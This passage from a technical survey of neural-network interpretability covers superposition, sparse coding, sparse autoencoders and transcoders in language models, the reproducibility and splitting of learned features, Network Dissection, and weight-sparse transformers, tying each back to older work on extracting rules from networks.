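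The modern work mainly adds a set of conditions to the older descriptions. Hinton and colleagues had already seen that coarse coding requires sparse features. The toy networks show how sparsity, importance and the number of units together determine which features share units. They also show that ordinary training finds such arrangements without anyone designing them.

### Evidence from language models

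*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls superposition "a widely accepted explanation" for polysemantic units. The evidence for it is less direct in real networks than in toy ones. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that units in InceptionV1's later layers, which detect rarer things, are more often polysemantic than those in earlier layers, as their theory predicts. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Geva and others found in 2020 that units in a small language model responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports that Gurnee and others (2023) found many features in superposition in early layers but dedicated units for some high-level features in middle layers.

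Counting the units that two classes share can exaggerate how much units mix features. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the most active 30 per cent of units in the language model GPT-2 for each class of text in several datasets. For the two classes of IMDB film reviews, the selections overlapped by more than 60 per cent, about twice the overlap expected by chance. But a shared unit may respond to something common to both classes, such as words about films.

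In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) tested a similar objection in nine language models with up to 70 billion parameters. If a unit responds to "bank" in a sentence about loans and in one about rivers, it may store two unrelated concepts, or it may respond only to the word itself. Ait Hou and Hwa took 407 words with at least two meanings and compared the units' activity when the same word had different meanings with their activity when different words had the same meaning.

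In every model, activity was more similar when two uses shared a word than when they shared a meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning. This gap is 45 per cent of the range between unrelated words and the same word used with the same meaning. In GPT-2, the gap fell from 74 per cent of that range in the early layers to 29 per cent in the late layers, as one would expect if the network first represents the word and then computes its meaning.

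A unit that responds to one word in all its meanings has a readable rule, like the unit that responds to everything green, so it shouldn't count as evidence for superposition. Ait Hou and Hwa propose a correction to the usual polysemanticity score. On GPT-2, the correction removed the label "polysemantic" from about 10 per cent of the units that had it, averaged over the layers. They regard this as a cautious minimum, since they corrected for only the 50 clearest word detectors per word. Most of the units kept the label, and the correction doesn't determine whether a shortage of units, chance or a rotation caused their mixing.

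*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) disputes the assumption that every feature is a single direction, citing earlier studies of small networks that represent some inputs as points on a circle or a lattice. A position on a circle, such as the hour on a clock, needs two coordinates, and neither alone gives the hour. Elhage and colleagues had considered features with several dimensions, and thought that nonlinear codes would be inefficient for most networks.

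The objection affects how one counts features. Suppose a network stores the seven days of the week as seven evenly spaced directions in a plane. One researcher could describe them as seven features in superposition, which works well because only one day applies at a time. Another could describe them as a single circular feature that needs exactly two dimensions, so there is no superposition. The order of the directions offers a clue, because seven unrelated labels could be arranged in any order. If Monday lies between Sunday and Tuesday, the circle captures the order of the days, which a list of seven features leaves out.

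## Sparse autoencoders: replacing units with learned features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of learned features, only a few of which are active for any one input. It can learn many more features than the layer has units, which is necessary if the layer stores features in superposition. The underlying idea, sparse coding, came from research on vision during the years when Craven and others were extracting rules from networks.

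### Sparse coding of images in 1996

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, wanted to explain why many cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at a particular place, angle and scale. They modelled a small patch of a photograph as a sum of patterns φ₁, φ₂ and so on, each multiplied by its own activity a₁, a₂ and so on. In a companion paper, *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, they write the cost that training minimizes as

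cost = Σ (image − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ / σᵢ)

The first sum runs over the pixels and measures how badly the patterns reproduce the patch. The second penalizes each activity aᵢ relative to its typical size σᵢ, and λ sets the balance between the two. One function they tried for S is the absolute value. If every σᵢ is 1, one pattern with an activity of 1 adds 1 to the second sum. Two perpendicular patterns with activities of 0.71 combine to something equally large but add 1.41, so training favours descriptions that use few patterns.

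Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on patches of 16 by 16 pixels. For each patch, the program searched for the activities that best balanced accurate reconstruction against sparsity, then adjusted the patterns to reduce the remaining error. Most of the patterns came to resemble short edges, like the images the cells respond to most strongly. Principal components of similar patches extend across the whole patch, and most do not resemble the images that any known cell responds to most strongly.

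In tests on artificial images, the method also recovered the patterns that made up the images when those patterns were not at right angles to each other, which principal component analysis can't do. The method also allows more patterns than the input has dimensions. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) studies this case.

The extraction methods of Towell and Shavlik, Thrun, and Craven did not use sparse coding. Most of them predate Olshausen and Field's image results, which appeared the year Craven finished his thesis. Olshausen and Field cited research on vision and unsupervised learning but nothing on rule extraction. Their method needs only a collection of lists of numbers, so in principle someone could have applied it to hidden activities instead of pixels.

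### From images to hidden activity

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the idea to a language model. (They credit Sharkey and others with focusing on sparse autoencoders first.) If x is the list of activities in a layer, the autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + c)

x′ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

and training reduces

loss = |x − x′|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first line, the encoder, subtracts a baseline b from the layer's activity and measures how far the result extends along one direction for each feature. The numbers in c act as thresholds, and ReLU sets every feature below its threshold to zero. The second line, the decoder, rebuilds the layer's activity by adding up the feature directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its feature's activity fᵢ.

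Both parts of the loss are necessary. Without the penalty on fᵢ, a list of features as long as the layer could copy each unit with no error, leaving the units as mixed as before. If the loss had no reconstruction term, switching every feature off would minimize it. Each dᵢ also has a fixed length of 1, because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the activities tiny and the directions long.

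The sparsity penalty makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate a feature's strength. For a single feature with a true strength of 1 and an estimated strength of f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, the estimate is 0.9.

The rotated "dog" and "night" units show what the penalty adds to component analysis. In the collection where most dogs appeared at night, the first principal component was a mixture of the two concepts. Suppose an autoencoder with two features, a baseline of zero and a very small penalty is trained to reproduce the same photos. Using the directions for "dog" and "night" takes one unit of activity for each concept present. Any other pair of directions that reproduces all the photos takes more activity in total, so the best solution is to separate the concepts, however often they occur together.

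Olshausen and Field's program searched for the best activities for each image, whereas the encoder calculates activities in one step. Bricken and colleagues preferred the encoder, although it is the weaker method, partly because it can handle more data. They also worried that a powerful search might recover features that the network cannot access. An encoder resembles the network's own layers, so its ability to read features should be similar to theirs.

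### Four thousand features from 512 units

The language model in the study is a small transformer, a type of network that reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It has one attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a layer of 512 hidden units like those in older networks. One of these units responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

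Bricken and colleagues had first tried to prevent mixing by training networks with very sparse activity, in some cases with only one unit active at a time. The units remained polysemantic, for a reason unrelated to superposition. Suppose a single on/off unit helps predict four equally common tokens, A to D, each indicated by its own feature. If the unit responds only to A, the prediction is certain a quarter of the time and a guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average error of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it responds to A and B, every prediction is a guess between two tokens, and the average error is only ln 2, or 0.69. The mixed unit therefore gives better predictions, even though it doesn't distinguish A from B.

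The researchers then froze the network and trained autoencoders on its hidden activations for eight billion tokens. The autoencoders ranged in size from 512 to 131,072 features, and most of the analysis concerns one with 4,096.

One of these features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of those that activate the feature, and 98 per cent of those that activate it strongly. The feature's direction has substantial weights on at least 27 units. When Bricken and colleagues looked at the 20 examples that activated each unit most strongly, they found only one Arabic example across all the units, so someone inspecting the layer unit by unit would have missed the concept.

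Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Holding the feature at its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers made it produce Arabic text. These effects are good evidence that the network uses the feature's direction, because the autoencoder was trained only on the hidden activity, not on what the network does with it.

Bricken and colleagues picked this feature because it is easy to test. To compare typical features with units, one of them rated a random sample of both without knowing which were features and which were units. The rater saw examples from the whole range of activity, not only the strongest. The ratings ran from 0 to 14 and covered confidence in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the examples and the tokens that the feature or unit made more likely. Anthropic's language model Claude also wrote explanations,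 then used them to predict which tokens each feature or unit would make more likely.

| Measure | Learned features | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Median human rating (out of 14) | 12 | 0 |
| Claude's accuracy in judging promoted tokens (chance: 50%) | 74% | 58% |
| Median correlation with the closest match in a second network | 0.72 | 0.46 |

The difference in ratings is large, but one of the study's authors did the rating, and the sample contained only 162 features and units. Of the 4,096 features, 460 were never or almost never active, and the analysis left them out. Weak responses also fitted the explanations less well than strong ones. Only 25 per cent of the tokens that barely activated the Arabic feature were Arabic.

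Neel Nanda repeated the work on another one-layer model and measured how many units each feature was spread across. A single unit accounted well for 4 per cent of the features, and a group of two to ten units did so for another 4 per cent. The other 92 per cent involved many units.

Bricken and colleagues measured a counterpart of fidelity by replacing the layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction and checking how much worse the model predicted text. The 4,096 features preserved 79 per cent of the layer's contribution to prediction, and the best autoencoder with 131,072 features preserved 94.5 per cent. These figures overstate how much of the layer a person understands, because the reconstruction includes features that nobody can explain.

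Researchers soon applied the method to much larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The autoencoders themselves become large. Bricken and colleagues estimated that, for a layer of 10,000 units, an autoencoder with 100 times as many features as units would need about 20 billion parameters.

### If-then rules between learned features

Rules can now relate features the way local extraction tried to relate units, with one feature active if certain others are. But an autoencoder only describes a layer's state, and a rule must also describe how one state produces the next. A transcoder does this by predicting a layer's output from its input, also through a large set of sparse features. According to *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), these features are also easier to interpret than an autoencoder's.

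Researchers link such features across layers in attribution graphs, which Ameisen and others introduced in 2025. For one particular text, the graph records how much each active feature contributes to later ones. If feature i has an activity fᵢ and an output direction dᵢ, and the encoder detects a later feature j along the direction eⱼ, then, with attention patterns and other text-dependent scaling held fixed,

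net input of j = Σᵢ fᵢ(dᵢ · eⱼ) + ε · eⱼ + constant

The term ε is the part of the layer's output that the transcoder does not reproduce. It has no name, but it can change whether feature j is on. Suppose two named features contribute 0.8 and 0.5 and the constant is −1. Without ε, the sum is 0.3 and feature j is on. If ε contributes −0.4, the sum is −0.1 and the feature is off.

Keeping the autoencoder's error term makes the account exact, but the term itself remains unexplained. Without it, the rule is readable but sometimes false. Thrun and Craven faced a similar choice between accuracy and a compact description.

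An attribution graph also covers only one text, whereas an extracted rule is supposed to hold for every input. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for general rules and placed their work in the tradition of rule extraction, citing the 1995 survey by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle. They studied the attention layers of GPT-2 small, which most feature graphs had treated as fixed. An attention layer uses the current token to determine which earlier tokens matter, then brings in information from them.

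The simplest rules have two conditions. For example, one learned feature is active if the current token is "then" and "If" occurred earlier. An absence rule adds an exception. One feature responds to the end of a web address, but "twitter" earlier in the text suppresses it. A counting rule depends on the number of occurrences. For instance, one feature responds more strongly the more often "games" appears.

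To find the two-condition rules, the program takes the 100 earlier-token features that most promote a given feature and pairs each with 100 current-token features. It then ranks the 10,000 pairs by their weights or by their estimated effect. Friedman and colleagues found that around 100 rules describe most features well, although features in later layers need more rules, and the rules fit them less closely.

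A description can therefore be long even when its conditions have names. A hundred rules for one feature is far more than the nine M-of-N rules that Towell and Shavlik extracted from a whole promoter network, though a language model has a far harder task.

The test was also lenient because the rules only had to distinguish the 100 texts that activated a feature most strongly from 100 that didn't activate it at all. Weak and intermediate responses did not count. The analysis also omits the autoencoder's error term.

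Exceptions were common, but it isn't clear how common. Friedman and colleagues write in their summary that more than a quarter of features have absence rules even in the first layer. For first-layer features with two conditions, they give the share as over a third in their introduction and as a majority in their results. The suppressing token appeared in between 5 and 25 per cent of the texts that matched a rule. A person who reads only a feature's strongest examples would rarely notice such an exception, because the suppressing token weakens the feature's activation.

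### Different training runs, different features

Rules between features explain the network less convincingly if the features depend on chance in the autoencoder's training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each autoencoder had 32,768 features, and the two saw the same data in the same order, differing only in their random starting weights.

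Two autoencoders could learn the same features in a different order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs the features to maximise their average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of the features met this standard. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30 per cent. Even across nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight.

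The unmatched features were harder to explain on average, but many were still interpretable. One, which had no real counterpart in the other list, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. A single training run therefore misses concepts that another run would find.

The result depends partly on the type of autoencoder. Those in the main experiment keep a fixed number of the most active features and set the rest to zero. Autoencoders with the older penalty on total activity agreed more between runs. Earlier studies of GPT-2 that used this older type with shorter feature lists had found over 90 per cent of features in both runs. Agreement also increased with longer training and decreased with longer lists.

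Bricken and colleagues used the older penalty when they found a median correlation of 0.72 between features from two separately trained networks. They compared when features were active rather than the features' directions, and they allowed several features to share the same closest match. Their result is therefore compatible with Paulo and Belrose's. Some features recur reliably, while others depend on the training run.

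More data may not remove the problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that similar functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. The loss has many local minima, and solutions with the same reconstruction error and sparsity have the same loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that even with perfect training, reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data.

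Paulo and Belrose conclude that a list of features usefully divides up activation space but should not count as the complete set the network "truly" uses. For rule extraction, this means two sets of rules could describe the same network equally well using different features. An intervention such as switching off the Arabic feature can still show that a particular direction matters, but not that the rest of the list is the only correct one.

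### Features that split when the list grows

The number of learned features also affects what each one means. With 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. With 4,096 they found three, and with 16,384 they found many more. In their larger sets, they found over a hundred features for the word "the", including one for its use in mathematical texts and another for its use in physics.

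The photo example shows how the penalty can cause this. A photo of a dog at night activates both "dog" and "night", for a penalty of 2. If the autoencoder has room for a third feature that points in the direction of this combination, the same photo activates only that feature, with an activity of 1.41, and the penalty drops to 1.41. For the collection with eight photos of a dog at night, two of a dog by day and two of night without a dog, the total penalty falls from 20 to 15.3. The best list is now "dog by day", "night without a dog" and "dog at night", so no single feature stands for "dog".

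Paulo and Belrose describe a similar case in language models, where a feature for words that start with L can fail to activate on "lion" because a more specific feature for that word activates instead. A rule based on the first feature's name would have an unexplained exception. They also cite work that used a second autoencoder to break features down into more specific ones, which suggests that features are not the smallest units of meaning either.

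Bricken and colleagues are less concerned about splitting. They suggest that a short list summarizes groups of closely related features and a longer one distinguishes them, so the right length depends on how much detail a reader needs. The three base64 features support this view. One responds mainly to letters and another to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded its examples and found ordinary text.

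Bricken and colleagues also think that the network itself may have a separate feature for "the" in physics. If "the" and "physics" each raised the probability of certain words separately, their effects could only add up. A feature for the combination allows a sharper prediction of the words that follow "the" in physics. But they admit that their penalty may favor combined features too strongly, and the photo example confirms that it can produce them even when the network has a direction for each concept.

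### Readable features in untrained networks

An autoencoder could also produce readable features because text itself has structure, even if the network has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) finds that the automatic scores researchers use to judge features do not separate trained networks from random ones. A high score alone is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the network learned.

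Bricken and colleagues had run a related check by shuffling the weights of their trained model. The autoencoder still found many single-token features, such as ones for "span" or "file", because different tokens produce different activity even in a random network. The other features responded to arbitrary parts of broad contexts such as computer code, which the researchers could not interpret. Single-token features are easy to explain, so a network with many of them could get a good average score without having learned any concepts.

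The stronger reply is that a feature's effect on the output can match what activates it. The Arabic feature responds to Arabic text and also makes Arabic characters more likely to come next. If the output weights were random, there would be no reason to expect this match. Scores based only on when a feature is active can't distinguish learned output weights from random ones, so interventions are a better test of whether a feature belongs to the network.

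### Known concepts and unknown ones

If a researcher already knows the concept and has labelled examples, a sparse autoencoder may offer little. The researcher can fit a direction to the examples, as Bullinaria did for vowels, whereas the autoencoder may split the concept across several features or miss it. Peng and others (2025), cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), recommend using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones.

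This answer gives up part of the original ambition but keeps the method's distinctive ability to reveal patterns nobody was looking for. Nobody had explicitly trained the small transformer to separate base64 strings that contain text from those that don't, and a researcher would have been unlikely to label examples of the difference. Bricken and colleagues found it through the feature. Someone extracting rules to find unfamiliar regularities, one of the purposes Craven gave for the field, could use a list of features in the same way and then check each discovery by other means.

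### Directions named by the model's vocabulary

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, describes a way to obtain named directions without training an autoencoder. The method calculates how a small change in a middle layer affects the final layer, and averages this effect over 1,000 texts and many positions. Combining the average with the model's output weights gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The direction named "soccer" is the one that, on average, most directly increases the model's tendency to output "soccer", now or later in the text.

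Bullinaria could not use output-weight projections to name intermediate concepts, but a language model's vocabulary is large enough to include words for many of them. When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, the directions for "nine" and then "seven" became prominent in successive layers, although the model wrote neither word.

As in a sparse autoencoder, there are more such directions than the layer has dimensions, and the researchers describe activity as a sum of a few of them, usually no more than 25. The directions come from the model's own weights, so they don't depend on random starting weights, but they do depend on the texts chosen for the average.

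To test whether these directions matter, the researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the chosen item's vocabulary direction for another item's, which brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 88 per cent of trials. They also split the model's overall activity pattern for each concept into the part that a few vocabulary directions could express and the remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the pattern's variance, but swapping it worked in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same strength, worked in 5 per cent.

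A large share of the variance can thus have little to do with what the model reports. But the vocabulary directions never account for more than 10 per cent of the activity in a layer, and they cover only concepts that fit into one token. When they are suppressed, the model still writes fluently and understands its input, but its more complex reasoning suffers. Rules in this vocabulary would describe some of the model's reasoning in readable terms but leave out most of the processing it uses to read and write.

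## Cases in which single units proved readable

Principal components, vocabulary directions and sparse autoencoders all replace a layer's units with other axes. This is worth the effort only if the units are hard to read, and in some networks many units are readable.

### Bands of activity in a logic network

Berkeley and four colleagues published an early case in 1995. A few years earlier, Mozer and Smolensky had written that if you open up a network "all you can see is a big pile of goo", as Berkeley recounts in *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?*. Berkeley's group looked inside a network that had learned to classify 576 short arguments and judge their validity. The first premise of each argument contained "or", "if … then" or "not both … and". The network had 14 inputs, ten hidden units and three outputs.

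The group recorded each hidden unit's activity for all 576 arguments and plotted the values as dots along a line. In many units the dots fell into separate bands. The researchers found "definite features" in most bands. These are inputs with the same value throughout the band, or pairs of inputs that are always equal or always opposite within it.

Hidden unit 8 had three bands of 192 arguments each. Its average activity was 0.03 for "or", 0.11 for "if … then" and 0.82 for "not both … and", so the unit identified the connective in every argument. A local method that cut the activity at 0.5 would not have distinguished "or" from "if … then".

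Berkeley concedes that unit 8 was not typical. For many units he found no label that fitted the whole unit, because its bands had different and often complicated conditions. Unit 3, for example, was close to zero for 456 of the arguments, and these had no definite feature in common. A definite feature is also weaker than a rule, because although every argument in the band has it, arguments outside the band may have it too.

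The type of unit matters here. Berkeley's group used "value units", whose activity follows a bell curve:

activity = e^(−π(net input − μ)²)

A value unit's activity is 1 when its net input equals μ, 0.46 when the net input is 0.5 away in either direction, and 0.04 when it is 1 away. A logistic unit is strongly active for any large net input, which many different combinations of inputs can produce. But a value unit is strongly active only when its net input is close to μ. Few combinations of on/off inputs add up to that value, so the cases that do are more likely to resemble one another. Cases with too much input and cases with too little both produce activity near zero, which helps explain why the band near zero often had no definite features.

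A value unit can also detect that two inputs are equal, which a single logistic unit cannot do. The symmetry network of Rumelhart and colleagues needed two hidden units, one for each direction in which the two halves could differ. One value unit with the same weights, no bias and μ at zero would be enough, because only symmetrical patterns give a net input of zero. Berkeley's group designed their analysis for value units, so the bands are weak evidence about the logistic units used in most networks of the time.

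The researchers got something close to an extracted rule. Every valid argument of the form "if A then B; A; therefore B" put the ten hidden units into the same ten bands. The definite features of those bands match the textbook rule of inference except for one condition, which the training examples never required. Parts of the rule are readable, but it describes a pattern across the whole layer. Berkeley suggested that the activities of hidden units may differ less from ordinary symbols than people had supposed, a conclusion that *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks* calls premature.

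### Do unit axes differ from random directions?

Finding a readable unit means less if any direction in activation space would be just as readable. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested this on networks that classify handwritten digits and photographs. They picked out the images that most activated a single unit, then did the same for a random direction, which is a randomly weighted sum of all the units in the layer. The images in each set seemed to share a theme, such as a particular stroke in the digits. They concluded that the space as a whole carries the meaning and that individual units are no easier to interpret than random directions.

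Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye and looked only at the strongest responses, which can make a mixed direction seem to represent a single concept. Suppose a layer has one unit for "dog", with activation p, and one for "night", with activation q. The photos that most activate the first unit all show dogs. The photos that score highest along the mixed direction (p + q)/√2 all show dogs at night, which is just as easy to name. But dogs by day and night photos without dogs also score half as high along that direction. Szegedy and colleagues note that this method does not explain how the network behaves on other inputs.

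Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the visual judgement with a measurement. They used images in which people had marked the regions belonging to 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each unit, they selected the 0.5 per cent of image positions where it was most active and compared them with the marked regions:

overlap = area in both / area in either

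In a collection with five photos of each of the four kinds, the "dog" unit picks out only the ten dog photos, for an overlap of 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the mixed direction picks out 15 photos, ten of which show dogs, so its overlap with "dog" is 0.67. If the threshold is raised so that only the five photos of dogs at night remain, the overlap falls to 0.5.

Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet to recognise places, then applied a random rotation to the 256 units in its last convolutional layer. The number of different concepts that matched at least one axis fell by 80 per cent. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. The network's answers need not change, because the next layer can reverse the rotation. A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop in both networks it tested.

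This is better evidence than a visual comparison that unit axes can be special, but the standard for each unit is low. A unit counted if its overlap with a concept was above 0.04. When the two cover equal areas, the unit needs only 8 per cent of its area on the concept. The standard can't be very high, because a unit that selects 0.5 per cent of positions can't reach an overlap above 0.1 with a concept that covers 5 per cent. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds did not change the ranking of networks.

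Network Dissection labeled each unit with only its best-matching concept. The unit in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and car fronts could therefore count as a detector for one of them, and the score would not show the other. The rotation experiment shows that concepts line up with units more often than expected by chance, but not how many of those units respond to more than one concept.

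Units probably align with concepts because the activation function is applied to each unit separately. Suppose a photo contains weak evidence for a dog (p = 0.3) and strong evidence for night (q = 1). If each concept has its own unit, ReLU leaves both values unchanged. If the units instead compute (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2, their values are 0.92 and −0.49, and ReLU sets the second to zero. Converting back to the original axes then gives 0.65 for both concepts, so the information about which was stronger is lost. With aligned units, a network can also use a bias to remove weak evidence for one concept without affecting the other.

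Researchers call the axes of such a layer a privileged basis. Features tend to align with these axes, but not always. Elhage and colleagues found ReLU units that each responded to several features.

### Transformers with almost all weights at zero

Giving each unit fewer connections should make single units more readable, since recovering a concept spread over many units takes many connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. Having few connections also makes local rule extraction easier, because a unit with four inputs has only 16 candidate rules.

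They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units and connections (a circuit) that could still do it with every other unit frozen at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well.

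The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. A node can be a hidden unit or one of the channels that carry information between layers. One hidden unit is positive after either kind of opening mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

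If d stands for a double mark and s for a single one, these two units behave like d + s and d − s. They have the same form as the rotated "dog" and "night" units, but they are easy to read because the sum indicates whether there is a mark and the difference indicates which kind. On/off rules would work as well, since the two kinds of mark never occur at the same position.

A second circuit counts how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list should dilute the average and mislead the model. Long lists did mislead it, along with dense models of similar ability. Unlike Towell and Shavlik's rules, this description allowed researchers to predict a mistake before anyone had seen it.

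The researchers chose three circuits for close study because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. Some units in the quotation-mark circuit kept their meaning across all the training text, but others did not. In harder tasks, concepts were often still "smeared across a number of nodes which also perform other tasks", though less than in dense models.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the network

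A small circuit can do a task without being what the network uses. The LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* repeats the main experiment on simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and the result on the third was weaker. But the search also found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten. Some units also changed their meaning once the rest of the network was removed.

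In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" for the first of two people in a sentence. During the search, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by using the second person's gender and reversing it. Many circuits did this and failed when both people had the same gender, whereas the full model was right in 81 per cent of those cases. The post's author objects to the search, not to sparse training itself. He or she set removed units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues had set them to their average values, and thinks that averages might have given more faithful circuits.

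One way round the search is to ask what each weight does across all kinds of text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time and had a language model describe the places where the predictions changed. They then restored the weight only where the description applied and measured how much of the damage this repaired (the "recovery"). They also restored it only where the description did not apply (the "inverse"). The score is

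score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

If the two restorations repair 80 and 10 per cent of the damage, the score is 0.8, which is above the 0.75 needed to pass. A description that applies to more than half of the text doesn't count.

| Model | Non-zero weights that pass on the text used for the description | Weights that pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model of Gao and colleagues (code) | 37.3% | 15.0% |
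| Sparse model trained on stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same layout and training text. Sparse training made reliable descriptions about six times as common. But for most of the non-zero weights in the best model, the language model found no short description that held up on new text. The fall from 12 to 0.4 per cent for Pythia also shows how easily a description can fit the examples it came from.

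### Circuits of ordinary units in dense language models

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that researchers gave up on the units of ordinary language models too soon. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers of 14,336 hidden units each. Earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders had used each layer's output, after a weight matrix has mixed the units' activities together. No activation function acts on the output values individually, so their axes are not privileged. Circuits based on the hidden units' own activities were about 100 times smaller than those based on the outputs.

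Their main test was whether the model makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are". They measured how strongly it preferred the right form of the verb to the wrong one, with all units outside the circuit frozen at their averages:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything frozen) / (whole model − everything frozen)

With a better method of estimating each unit's influence, about 200 units gave a faithfulness close to 1. Freezing those units removed nearly all of the preference. Circuits of autoencoder features were no smaller. Unlike these features, units need no extra training, leave no unexplained error term and do not change from one autoencoder to the next.

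However, the units in a sparse circuit may not be readable. The test covers only one kind of sentence, and a unit that responds to several features can seem to respond to just one on a narrow set of inputs. For example, the "dog or night" unit in the first photo network would look like a perfect dog detector if tested only on daytime photos.

The connections are also far less sparse than the units. Starting from the 1,000 most influential units, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach faithfulness above 80 per cent. That averages 100 incoming connections per unit, so a per-unit rule could still be very long.

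Researchers studied the meanings of units more closely using questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their program found 257 influential units. The researchers chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing the "state" group did not alter the top answer, but changing any of the other five did. A single unit from "say a capital" could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

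Some units fit their group's name only loosely. One unit in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues also admit that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily.

Later work in 2026 partly supports this. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) also built graphs from single units, but described each unit's positive and negative activity separately because the two can differ. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared units with transcoder features on 30 prompts. At practical sizes, the publicly released Gemma Scope transcoders accounted for more of the model's computation than the same number of units did, but another type of transcoder did not. A commenter on the LessWrong post suspects that neuron-level circuits may also look smaller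 than they are, because freezing many units at once lets their effects cancel, but says he hasn't checked.

### What readable units cost

Thrun had objected that building networks for extraction would discourage the distributed codes that help them generalize. Bau and colleagues' rotation experiment rules out the strongest version of this objection. The same network can give identical answers whether its axes are readable or unreadable, so a layer does not gain accuracy from having its concepts spread across units instead of aligned with them.

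Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models, built to remove superposition, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. When they kept the total number of weights fixed and set more of them to zero, the circuits became smaller but the predictions got worse. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights had smaller circuits and better predictions, which fits the theory that units mix concepts when there are too few of them. The researchers have not yet kept models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

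Part of this inefficiency comes from the hardware and the training method rather than from how the network represents concepts. Graphics processors are built for dense tables of numbers and handle scattered non-zero weights badly, and the training method leaves many units permanently inactive. Gao and colleagues expect improvements but doubt that sparse models will ever be as efficient as dense ones.

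The measured disadvantage of sparsity therefore supports Hinton and colleagues' claim that distributed codes are economical. It provides little evidence either way about the other advantage they claimed, generalization, which was the one Thrun had in mind. Testing that would require comparing a sparse and a dense model with the same overall accuracy on new combinations of familiar concepts.

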